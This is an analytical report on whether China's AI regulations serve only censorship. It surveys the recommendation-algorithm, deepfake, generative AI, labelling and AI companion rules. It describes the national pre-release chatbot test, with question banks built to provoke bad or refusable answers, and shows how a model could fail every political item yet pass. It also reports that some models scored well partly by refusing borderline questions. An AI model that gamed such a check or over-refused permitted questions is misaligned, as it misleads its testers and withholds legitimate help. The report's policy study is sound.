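# The claim that China's AI regulations are only about censorship

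## China's AI rules and the claim made about them

China was among the first countries to write binding national rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The earliest took effect in March 2022 and governs the algorithms that recommend content online. Later ones deal with deepfakes, chatbots, labels on AI-generated material and, since July 2026, AI companions. Critics outside China often describe these rules as an extension of the state's existing internet censorship. The bluntest version of this criticism is that the rules are only about censorship.

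Some specialists in Chinese technology policy reject the blunt form of the claim but accept much of the milder one. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that information control is "a central goal" of the first three rules, but that they also contain "many other notable provisions."

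Censorship, strictly, means removing or blocking content. "Information control" also covers promoting content, so it is a better term for what both sides have in mind. The rules on recommendation algorithms also require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a stock phrase for uplifting material that the Communist Party approves of, and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to match government priorities.

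### The regulator and the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has led most of this rule-making. Sheehan told the writer Grace Shao in an interview, aiproem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, that the state created the CAC in 2014 largely to bring the Chinese internet under political and ideological control. The agency has close ties to the party's propaganda apparatus, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

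The work of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has never been limited to speech. The technology site Gizmodo reported in 2023 that the CAC had forced the ride-hailing company Didi out of app stores in 2021, days after Didi raised $4.4 billion on the stock market. Gizmodo also reported that the CAC had played a leading role in drafting two of the country's main data privacy laws.

The CAC has not always been in charge of AI. Sheehan divides the history into three periods. From 2017 to 2020, the ministries for science and for industry had the most influence, and their job was to promote the technology. From 2021 to 2023, the CAC wrote the first binding rules for companies. Then, on Sheehan's account, the top leadership decided that a regulator so focused on content and ideology needed a counterweight, and made the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency,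 a coordinator across AI policy. Sheehan heard this from contacts, and the details remain secret, but the signatures on the rules fit it. The planning agency signed none of them before 2023, and on the AI companion rules of 2026 its name comes second, after the CAC's.

The main binding instruments, by the date on which they took effect, are these:

| In force from | Instrument | Subject |
|---|---|---|
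| 1 March 2022 | The 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules | Algorithms that choose and rank what people see online, with clauses on prices and work schedules |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis rules | AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, including deepfakes |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI measures | Chatbots and other generative services open to the public |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content |
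| January 2026 | Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law | AI provisions within a general statute |
| 15 July 2026 | AI companion rules | Services that offer lasting emotional interaction with a humanlike AI |

Dates in the literature can be confusing because many writers date a regulation by the day it was published. Sheehan's "2021 regulation" is the first entry in the table, and officials signed it on 31 December 2021. The "2022 rules for deep synthesis" are the second entry.

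Six is a minimum. Sheehan wrote in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (June 2026) that there were "over a half-dozen" binding national AI regulations, and the guess in the interview with Shao was eight or nine. The total also depends on what counts as an AI regulation. For the 2023 paper, Sheehan counted only national documents that explicitly and primarily target AI or algorithms. That test excludes the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and would also exclude the Cybersecurity Law.

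The CAC's most visible routine task comes from the generative AI measures, which require providers to file services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people with the authorities. The agency publishes the results. According to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, and a further 955 applications that run on an already filed model had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. One of the 133 services added to the main list in September and October was an AI companion.

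China's binding AI rules are accompanied by many other documents that have less force or different authors. Three government departments have issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. The title suggests guidance, and in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, the Xinhua reporters Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) present the document largely as encouragement, with 19 typical uses for agents. A draft on digital virtual humans, the computer-generated figures that appear in livestreams and customer service, came out for comment in April 2026. Four months later, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, the competition-law scholar Chen (2026) was still urging officials to bring it into force.

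On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court also issued guidelines on liability for deepfakes, false AI output and algorithmic price discrimination, which means using data about customers to charge them different prices for the same product. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) quotes the head of the court's research office on the need to protect consumers who cannot be expected to spot every deception. The guidelines came from the court rather than the CAC, so an argument that rests on the CAC's character does not apply directly to them.

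China still has no comprehensive AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found none by its cutoff of 15 August 2026, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the same on 4 November. The day before, an official of the planning agency had promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. The national legislature's standing committee closed a session on 6 November, and the measures listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) include the ratification of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no domestic AI statute.

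China regulates AI through a series of narrow rules instead of one law, an approach officials defend with the catchphrase *xiao, kuai, ling* (small, fast, flexible). Regulators wrote these rules over more than four years, under different political conditions and for different technologies. A claim about the purpose of "China's AI regulations" has to be true of all of them, which is a demanding standard.

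### Who says what

The statement closest to the claim dates from April 2023, when the CAC published its draft of the generative AI measures. Michael Caster, who ran the Asia digital programme of the free-expression organisation Article 19, told Gizmodo that the party would use them to "carry out the same function of censorship, surveillance, and information manipulation" as its earlier laws. He worried that a chatbot might get its maker into trouble by translating a foreign article, explaining how to get around the national internet filter, or merely acknowledging Uyghur history, since the authorities have treated Uyghurs as extremists and the draft banned extremist content.

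Caster's judgement is severe, but he was speaking of one draft and how the party would use it. His remark does not rule out clauses with other purposes. The same article listed several, including a ban on discrimination by race or gender, and reported that most of the safeguards resembled those AI safety experts elsewhere were asking for.

Yaqiu Wang, then the senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch, said in the same article that officials could already punish companies for unwelcome speech and that the guidelines were "just a convenient tool they can point to". If so, the text of a rule is a poor guide to what the state will do, whether its clauses are generous or repressive.

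American politicians have mostly raised other concerns. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, warned in 2023 that Chinese AI models could help perfect an "Orwellian techno-totalitarian surveillance state". He was criticizing the models, not the rules. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, cited China's regulatory efforts as a reason for Congress to act before a rival could "write the rules of the road". Neither man claimed that the rules are only about censorship, and neither did Caster or Wang. Somebody may well have made that claim outright, but it appears most clearly in the writing of people who deny it.

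The plainest denial is in *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an August 2023 commentary from MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China: "it would be a mistake to see censorship as the only driver". The commentary doesn't name anyone who makes this mistake. It argues that Chinese regulators had also targeted addiction, financial risk and scams, and had written special provisions for children and the elderly. But it concedes that the CAC, because of its mandate, is mainly interested in limiting chatbots' influence on public opinion.

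MERICS was also writing about a later version of the measures than the one Caster had read. Between April and August the CAC had exempted research and all applications not open to the public, and had softened a requirement that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. These revisions were some of the heaviest the agency had ever made to a regulation, and they narrowed the reach of the measures considerably. But public chatbots still had to stay within the party's limits on information, which was the part that had alarmed Caster.

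Sheehan's work supplies much of the evidence against the blunt claim that China's AI regulations are only about censorship, but the 2023 paper and the interview with Shao address other views. In the paper, Sheehan criticized Western commentary for dismissing the regulations as irrelevant, on the grounds that the party can ignore its own rules, and for using them as a prop in arguments about American policy. In the interview, Sheehan singled out the misconceptions that China does not seriously regulate AI and that Xi Jinping personally decides what the rules say.

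Sheehan agrees with the critics on some points. In the June 2026 essay, Sheehan writes that the regulations "initially focused on making sure AI didn't disrupt the country's censorship apparatus" and expanded from about mid-2024 onward to cover labelling, psychological harm and job losses. Sheehan also calls control of chatbot output the "primary goal" of the generative AI measures, and considers those measures by far the most consequential of the rules. This sequence is slightly oversimplified, because the 2023 paper found protections for workers and limits on price discrimination in the first rule. The two accounts are consistent if the essay describes what officials cared about most and the paper describes everything in the text.

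Zhuang (2026), China's chief internet regulator, describes a similar widening in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the party journal *Qiushi*. Zhuang writes that regulation is expanding from mainly content to include conduct and the actors themselves, and that it now also covers algorithms, large models and agents. Zhuang also repeats Xi's warning that a party that cannot master the internet cannot stay in power for long, and evidently sees broader regulation and the security of party rule as parts of the same project.

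### Three readings of the claim

The argument is harder to settle in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears throughout these documents, means both "safety" and "security". For example, providers of certain algorithms must complete what Sheehan translates as an "algorithm security self-assessment", though he notes that "safety" would also work. English readers will associate "security" with the state and "safety" with the user. Sheehan advises readers to judge the meaning from context and not to take every *anquan* as a sign that Beijing shares Western worries about dangerous AI.

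The claim itself can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

(a) *Every provision is censorship.* This is a claim about the text of the regulations, so one clear counterexample disproves it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes a possible counterexample, the duty to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This duty does not seem to control any information.

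(b) *Censorship is the main purpose.* This reading concerns motive and weight, which counting clauses can't settle. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) lists six kinds of conduct that the companion rules forbid. Content that incites subversion or splits the country comes first. The other five include encouraging self-harm, extracting private information and fostering emotional dependence. Critics can cite the first item, while defenders can cite the others because they make up most of the list. Better evidence would be why officials began to write a rule, what a company has to do before it may launch a product, and what conduct leads officials to act against a company. The answer may also differ from rule to rule. "Censorship" has to mean information control in the broad sense here, because a narrow definition would defeat this reading on a technicality.

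(c) *The other provisions exist, but they are idle or serve political stability.* People who make this version of the claim accept that the text is broad but doubt that the breadth matters. Wang's remark is a reason to ask whether the protections are enforced. Even if the protections serve stability, they can also benefit people. Sheehan told Shao that the government wants to respond both to actual job losses from AI and to people's worry about them. Officials have accordingly pressed platforms to tone down alarming posts, while labour mediation bodies have declared that replacing a worker with AI is not a lawful ground for dismissal. The first measure is information control. The second may be just as much about keeping the peace, but it still benefits a worker who gets a job back.

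## The case that the rules are about political control

The best evidence for this view predates the rules and comes from a dispute over a news app. That dispute also explains why China's first AI regulation dealt with something as ordinary as recommended articles.

### The quarrel over Toutiao

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app, with an algorithm that picked stories to match each user's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company did not want to teach its users values and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. But Xi had declared earlier that year that official media must bear the party's surname, and later in December the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that an age of algorithms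 needed editors-in-chief more than ever.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) searched past state media coverage for the term "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), which appears in the title of the 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules. Until late 2016, business and technology stories mentioned it in passing every couple of months. Then articles about its dangers multiplied, and from 18 to 20 September 2017 the *People's Daily* website published an article each day attacking recommendation algorithms, and Toutiao in particular. The first complained that algorithms had replaced human editors, and the second that they trapped readers in an "information cocoon". The third dealt with copyright and harm to creators, and ended by calling on the government to improve its regulations.

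Officials punished the company long before they wrote the rules. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app had a new default feed, the "New Era Channel", filled with news that suited the party. The following April the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. In December 2019 the CAC issued a regulation requiring platforms to use their algorithms to promote "positive" information and to adjust trending lists by hand. Both duties reappear in the 2022 rules.

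Sheehan argues that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for deciding to feature a story, and that Toutiao had handed that decision to software. Officials seem to have added the clauses on user rights and business practices later, while developing the text. If so, the regulation would probably have existed without these consumer clauses, but not without the clauses on content.

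But Toutiao also ran dubious medical advertisements, and an employee of a different app told Sheehan that their team added sexual content whenever monthly user numbers dipped. A regulator with no political aims might have stepped in too. Political control also explains the deep synthesis rules less well. Sheehan traces those rules to worries about online content too, but the face-swap video that set off the Chinese debate in 2019 first raised questions about copyright and actors' rights over their own faces.

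### The ideological clauses

Parts of the 2022 rules read like a reply to Zhang. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", in the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Under article 11, they must manually adjust front pages and pop-up windows as well as trending lists. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision. The rules therefore require platforms to adjust these lists in the state's favour while barring them from doing so for their own benefit.

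Between the draft and the final version, officials also deleted a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", leaving that article with only a ban on tagging users with keywords from unlawful or harmful content. The same revision added protections for the elderly and a ban on monopolistic conduct, so the deletion is not clear evidence that officials put politics ahead of fairness.

The generative AI measures are more explicit. According to Qi's *AI in Chains*, article 4 requires a chatbot's output to adhere to "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The output must not incite people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, or contain "false or harmful" information. Qi expected companies to censor heavily because Chinese officials apply those words so broadly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*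 (2025) notes that article 4 also includes duties to avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business and respect individual rights.

### Who has to register

China's algorithm registry starts with algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a condition that the generative AI measures later adopted. The same condition determines who must carry out a security assessment. A registry designed to prevent injury would start with the algorithms most likely to hurt someone. Under the current wording, a system that could ruin a person's health or finances may not have to register, even though one that ranks celebrity gossip does.

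The rules never define the phrase, however, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that officials apply it to every AI service open to the public. By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and about two-thirds of the entries were generative AI services. The trigger is good evidence of what worried the drafters in 2021, but weaker evidence of what the registry does now.

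In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used screenshots from the registry's user manual to work out what a filing contains. A company names each training data set and its source, states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and uploads a security self-assessment. It does not appear to hand over its code. The public sees about a page of generalities. The entry for the trending list on Weibo, a microblogging platform, contains only what an outsider could have guessed: the algorithm adds up measures of searching, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

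According to Pi and colleagues, the self-assessment forms for recommendation and ranking systems focus on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Developers of large models must also submit their lists of blocked keywords and their test questions, and go through rounds of consultation and testing with local CAC offices that have no explicit legal basis.

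The first of those two forms does not fit easily with the political reading, but Sheehan and Du still see the registry as confirming the party's role as final judge, because ordinary citizens have no part in checking algorithms for bias and the government alone defines security and risk.

How much power this gives the state depends on whether registration works as a licence. As written, the 2022 rules only create a record. A company files within ten working days of starting its service, and officials must issue a number within 30 working days if the documents are complete. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two scholars' views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan says regulators came to treat registration more like licensing.

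For public chatbots, Sheehan seems to be right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the security assessment comes before public release, and Pi and colleagues call registration a precondition for entering the market. Sheehan adds that some companies waited several months for approval, and others switched to industrial uses of AI after looking at the requirements. Zhang's description may fit the lighter local registration for applications that run on a model that has already been filed.

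### The test before release

A chatbot must pass a test to be approved. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the current test. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The list of risks and the testing method are in appendices labelled "for reference", but Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for registering a large model.

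The standard names 31 risks in five categories. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke bad answers, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each of the others. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. Multiplying out the minimums gives these totals:

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
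|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | none |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none |
| All categories | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

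Both sides can cite this table. Twenty-one of the 31 risks concern discrimination, commercial violations or personal rights. Only eight come under core socialist values, and just three of those are plainly about the state: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. The other five are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Critics can reply that the core socialist values category comes first and requires twice as many keywords per risk as discrimination, while the commercial and personal rights categories require none.

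The 90 percent pass mark is a weak political filter. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions and includes the minimum of 50 on each of the three plainly political risks. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 75 political questions. A chatbot that got all 75 wrong and everything else right would score 92.5 percent and pass.

For a second, stricter test, the company writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse to answer. It must include at least 20 for each risk in the first two categories but does not have to include any for the others. The chatbot may answer no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300. If the company wrote 500 questions, with 20 for each of the three political risks, about 36 of the 300 would concern those risks, so the chatbot in the example would fail.

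A company can't solve the problem by making its chatbot refuse everything political, either. A third set of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age and health, and the chatbot may refuse at most 5 percent of the sample. The limit curbs excessive censorship, but it also means that the chatbot has to talk about the political system without harming the national image. That requirement is certainly information control, though it is hard to call it censorship in the strict sense.

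The political category can also cover more than the headings suggest. In 2024 Fudan University and a government-linked standards institute published a companion set of test questions. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that the set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and that academic research or public art can count as "terrorism and extremism". The questions are not part of the standard, but the institute helped draft it.

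*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,100 of these companion questions and 203 new ones about the Chinese constitution. The Chinese models complied more often in every category. Their lead was largest on the constitution and core socialist values and smaller on commercial matters, which suggests that Chinese chatbots differ most from foreign ones on politics. Yet five of the 11 foreign models reached the pass mark, including models from the Claude and GPT families. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, just above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0. Some models scored highly partly because they refused borderline questions, which the third set of questions would penalise.

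### "Safety" as control

Colville used the standard to argue against the idea that China and the West increasingly mean the same thing by AI safety. He accepts that some of the 31 risks match international practice and that the tests offer citizens some protection, but argues that the regime's political security has priority. He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. Three answers to one question are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the companion set, which classes Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to unity.

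*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, goes further. It says that China defines AI safety as loyalty to core socialist values and political stability, and "not as protecting users from harm or bias". The standard contradicts the last point, because it lists nine kinds of discrimination and its risks include harm to a person's physical or mental health and invasion of privacy.

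ASPI's experiment is more persuasive than its definition. ASPI collected 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, Falun Gong and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and added three control groups of 10 to 20 images each. It asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

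Alibaba's Qwen3 VL answered fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive prompts on Alibaba's own international cloud service. Through an American host, the same model answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. So some of the censorship comes from filters around the model, and some appears to be in the model itself. On Alibaba's service, Qwen also refused 15 percent of the control prompts, which were mostly about protests in other countries, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Baidu's Ernie and DeepSeek hardly ever refused, but their descriptions of Tiananmen tended to leave out words like "crackdown".

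Ryan and colleagues caution that ChatGPT also showed signs of moderating its answers, that DeepSeek may have left things out because it is a weaker model, and that the rules do not specify how a model should describe an image that a user supplies. They also did not use access points in China, because these require a Chinese phone number or a business account. The experiment therefore shows how these models behave outside China, and the link to the regulations is an inference, though a reasonable one.

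A third criticism comes from free-speech advocates. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, call the Chinese system "censorship by design". They point out that the generative AI measures require truthful and objective training data but forbid data that would lead a model to challenge the existing order or harm China's image, so developers have to leave out politically sensitive material. Their comparison of six jurisdictions ranked the United States first and China last in protecting free expression in AI, with the European Union, Brazil, South Korea and India in between. The ranking covers only speech, so it doesn't measure whether the same rules protect delivery drivers or shoppers.

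This is strong evidence that political control was the main aim of the 2022 rules and the generative AI measures, but it doesn't show that control was the only aim. The list of 31 risks, the most detailed piece of evidence, is mostly about other things.

Much of the wider literature on Chinese AI and repression also concerns how the state uses AI, rather than what it requires of companies that sell chatbots. Most of ASPI's other chapters describe its use by police, courts, prisons and censors, including a prison that monitors inmates' faces. The two subjects overlap in online censorship, because Chinese law obliges platforms to remove banned content. Ryan and colleagues found that this obligation has created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms.

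## The case that the rules cover more than censorship

The 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules are a hard test for the argument that China's AI rules cover more than censorship, because they grew out of the dispute over Toutiao and the party's wish to decide what appears in a news feed. DigiChina publishes a translation with the Chinese text beneath it, so readers can check how many of the 35 articles concern something other than censorship.

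### The 35 articles

The first five articles cover purpose, scope, the agencies in charge and general principles. Article 1 puts socialist core values and national security ahead of citizens' rights. Article 2 lists the types of algorithm the rules cover, including "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms, which send jobs to drivers and couriers and seem out of place in a regulation about online content.

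Articles 6 to 15 are about running an information service and contain most of the ideological clauses, including the duty to fill front pages with approved material. Article 9 requires platforms to delete unlawful content and report it, and article 13 restricts news to licensed services and approved sources. But the same chapter forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (article 8), fake accounts and fake likes (article 14), and the use of algorithms to obstruct a rival's service or monopolise a market (article 15). Article 15 first appeared in the final version, which the market regulator co-signed, and Sheehan thinks that regulator probably asked for it. Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicates, break up runs of similar items and make their ranking rules easier to understand.

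Articles 16 to 22 are headed "User Rights Protection". A platform must tell users that it uses a recommendation algorithm and publish the basic principles. It must offer them either a version not based on their personal characteristics or a way to switch recommendations off, and it must let them delete the tags it has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' interests, the platform must give them an explanation. It may not use recommendations to get minors addicted, or show them things that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour. It must consider what older people need when they travel, shop or see a doctor, and look out for fraud. Article 20 protects workers, article 21 protects customers, and article 22 requires a complaints channel with stated deadlines.

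The last 13 articles cover registration, assessment, inspection and penalties.

The table sorts all 35 articles by main subject. The count is original to this report, and a few borderline articles could go in other categories. "Mixed" articles combine information control with another aim.

| Main subject | Articles | Number | Mixed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information control | 6, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 6 | 6, 9, 11, 14 |
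| User rights and protection | 8, 12, 16, 17, 18, 19, 22 | 7 | 12, 18, 19 |
| Business conduct | 7, 15, 20, 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Principles and procedure | 1–5, 23–35 | 18 | 1, 23, 24, 27, 33 |

Article 18 protects children partly by restricting what platforms may show them. Article 7 lists data protection and ethics review alongside the vetting of user posts. Under four of the mixed procedural articles, an algorithm's influence on public opinion determines who faces closer supervision.

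Excluding those on principles and procedure, the regulation has 17 articles. Six are mainly about information control, or ten if every article partly about it is counted. The other seven (8, 15, 16, 17, 20, 21 and 22) cover other subjects, so not every provision is censorship, even in a regulation that began as a way to control the news.

Article counts can't measure importance, though, and some of the user rights also suit the party. Someone who switches off personalised recommendations may get the general feed, which the platform must still fill with approved material. The user avoids the company's profiling, but the state still chooses the news. The rights also do little for people whose posts disappear. In *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) examined "shadow banning", in which a platform quietly makes a user's posts harder to find, and concluded that the Chinese rules fall short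 on fairness, transparency and redress.

### What a food-delivery app has to do

Consider an app that gives each courier a deadline and sets each customer's delivery fee.

For the courier, the main provision is article 20. The app must protect the courier's right to pay and rest, and improve its algorithms for order allocation, the make-up and payment of wages, working hours, and rewards and penalties. The English translation leaves out the penalties, but the Chinese text includes them, so the article covers a fine for lateness. It contains no numbers, so it doesn't settle how many minutes a three-kilometre trip should take or how large the fine may be.

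In an official letter, *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation addressed public concern that couriers' traffic violations kept shortening delivery estimates. If couriers save time by running red lights, and the app uses their trips to set estimates, the next courier gets a tighter deadline. Officials guided platforms to remove suspiciously fast trips and trips with violations from the data, and to show customers a range of times instead of an exact minute.

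The main provision for customers is article 21. Suppose two neighbours order the same noodles at the same moment, and the app charges one 6 yuan for delivery and the other 3, because the first orders every day and never compares prices. The article forbids this if the difference is "unreasonable". It would allow a higher fee for everyone during a rainstorm, since that fee doesn't depend on who the customer is. Whether it would allow a discount for new customers is less clear, because it never defines "unreasonable".

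The customer can also delete a tag such as "likes late-night fried chicken". It is less clear whether a courier can demand an explanation for a lost bonus, because the right to an explanation belongs to "users", article 20 uses the word "workers", and no provision specifies whether a worker counts as a user. The app must also follow the content rules, but these have little relevance to a list of noodle shops.

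### How couriers got into the rules

The worker clause began with a magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". About 6 million people delivered food in China at the time, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had almost 98 percent of the market. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) recounts that the magazine interviewed dozens of couriers, employees and academics. It found that couriers sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and that the apps sometimes routed them against traffic or through walls.

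The article drew more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month. The day after it appeared, Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible time" for couriers, and Ele.me added a button that let customers agree to wait five minutes longer. Critics replied that Ele.me had passed the problem to its customers. State media joined the criticism, and the well-known television anchor Bai Yansong urged the platforms to treat their workers as people and not machines. In January 2021 an Ele.me courier set himself on fire over withheld wages of 5,000 yuan (about $770).

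In July 2021 the market regulator, the CAC and five other agencies issued guidelines on couriers' rights. In the first provision, they told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set and judge deliveries. Platforms should instead use a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) that weighs several factors and loosens the time limits. The agencies also called for couriers to earn at least the minimum wage. On 27 August that year, the CAC published its draft of the 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules, which included a clause on algorithms that schedule work.

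People who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the worker provisions, which is the best evidence for a direct link. Sheehan can find no clear connection between the clause and the usual concerns of the CAC or the other agencies that signed the rules, so something other than content control must have led to the clause.

Politics played some part in this. The article came out just as the government was turning against its largest technology companies, and Sheehan and Du suspect that an earlier government, still championing those companies, might have found it too inflammatory. Police also detained couriers who organised strikes themselves. Sheehan attributes the CAC's sensitivity to public anger to its job of monitoring and censoring online discussion. That job puts the agency in a good position to learn what people are complaining about,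 and in this case it addressed some of their complaints in a regulation.

### Deepfakes, consent and labels

The deep synthesis rules combine personal and political protections more closely. A company whose tool can alter someone's face or voice must remind the user to get that person's consent, but doesn't have to check that the user has it. The rules also require a hidden digital mark in all generated or altered content, and a conspicuous label where the public might mistake it for something real. The same rules require companies to keep to the "correct political direction" and to carry out a security assessment if a tool could produce content that touches on national security or the nation's image.

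Concern for individuals was part of the Chinese debate from early on. In April 2019, two months after a face-swap video started that debate, a legislative subcommittee proposed banning the use of technology to fabricate a person's likeness. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people worried about how it would use their faces. The CAC issued a hurried rule on audio and video services in November.

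Business also influenced the rules. In 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the term, but also something like Tencent's broad definition. Sheehan suggests the campaign may have helped bring ordinary AI-generated text and images under the rules.

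The labelling measures of 2025 extended these duties from the companies that make content to the platforms that spread it. A service that generates a picture or video must record its origin in the file's metadata, in addition to any visible label. Platforms must check the files that users upload. They must label content as AI-generated if the metadata shows that it is, as possibly AI-generated if there is no metadata but the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only detects traces of AI. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels.

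One reason for such rules is fraud. In May 2023 police in the northern city of Baotou described how a businessman surnamed Guo had received a video call from someone with the face and voice of a friend. The caller asked for help with a deposit, and Guo sent 4.3 million yuan, roughly $600,000. Police and banks stopped most of the money before the swindlers could move it.

The fraud took place in April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rules came into force. Labels would probably not have prevented it, since a swindler on a live call has no reason to use a tool that adds one. Identity checks are more promising, because if a swindler has used a lawful tool, police can ask the company who the customer was. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists real-identity verification among the duties under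 the deep synthesis rules.

Metadata that helps a bank employee recognise a fake can also help a censor trace who made a satirical video of a party leader. Labels and real-name checks also serve both purposes, so counting them only as fraud prevention or only as censorship would be arbitrary.

### AI companions

The AI companion rules of July 2026 are stronger evidence, because most of their detailed duties concern harm to the user. Customer-service bots, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't offer continuing emotional contact.

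The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles into Japanese. Under article 13, if a user shows extreme mood swings, the companion must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 10 bars companies from designing a companion with the goal of replacing human contact, controlling the user's mind or creating dependence. Under article 19, when a user asks to leave, the companion must end the conversation without trying to prolong it.

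The rules are strictest for minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer any other companion to a child under 14. Parents must be able to see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. For elderly users, the final text requires warnings, guidance and quick answers to requests for help. The December 2025 draft also banned companions that simulate an elderly user's relatives, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Officials dropped that ban from the final text.

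The security assessment also differs from the algorithm registry, which starts with influence on public opinion. A companion service has to be assessed before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment's seven named topics include how well the company recognises and handles users in crisis, how long people use the service, how old they are, and what protections exist for minors and the elderly. A regulator who cared only about political speech would have little need to know how long people use a companion service.

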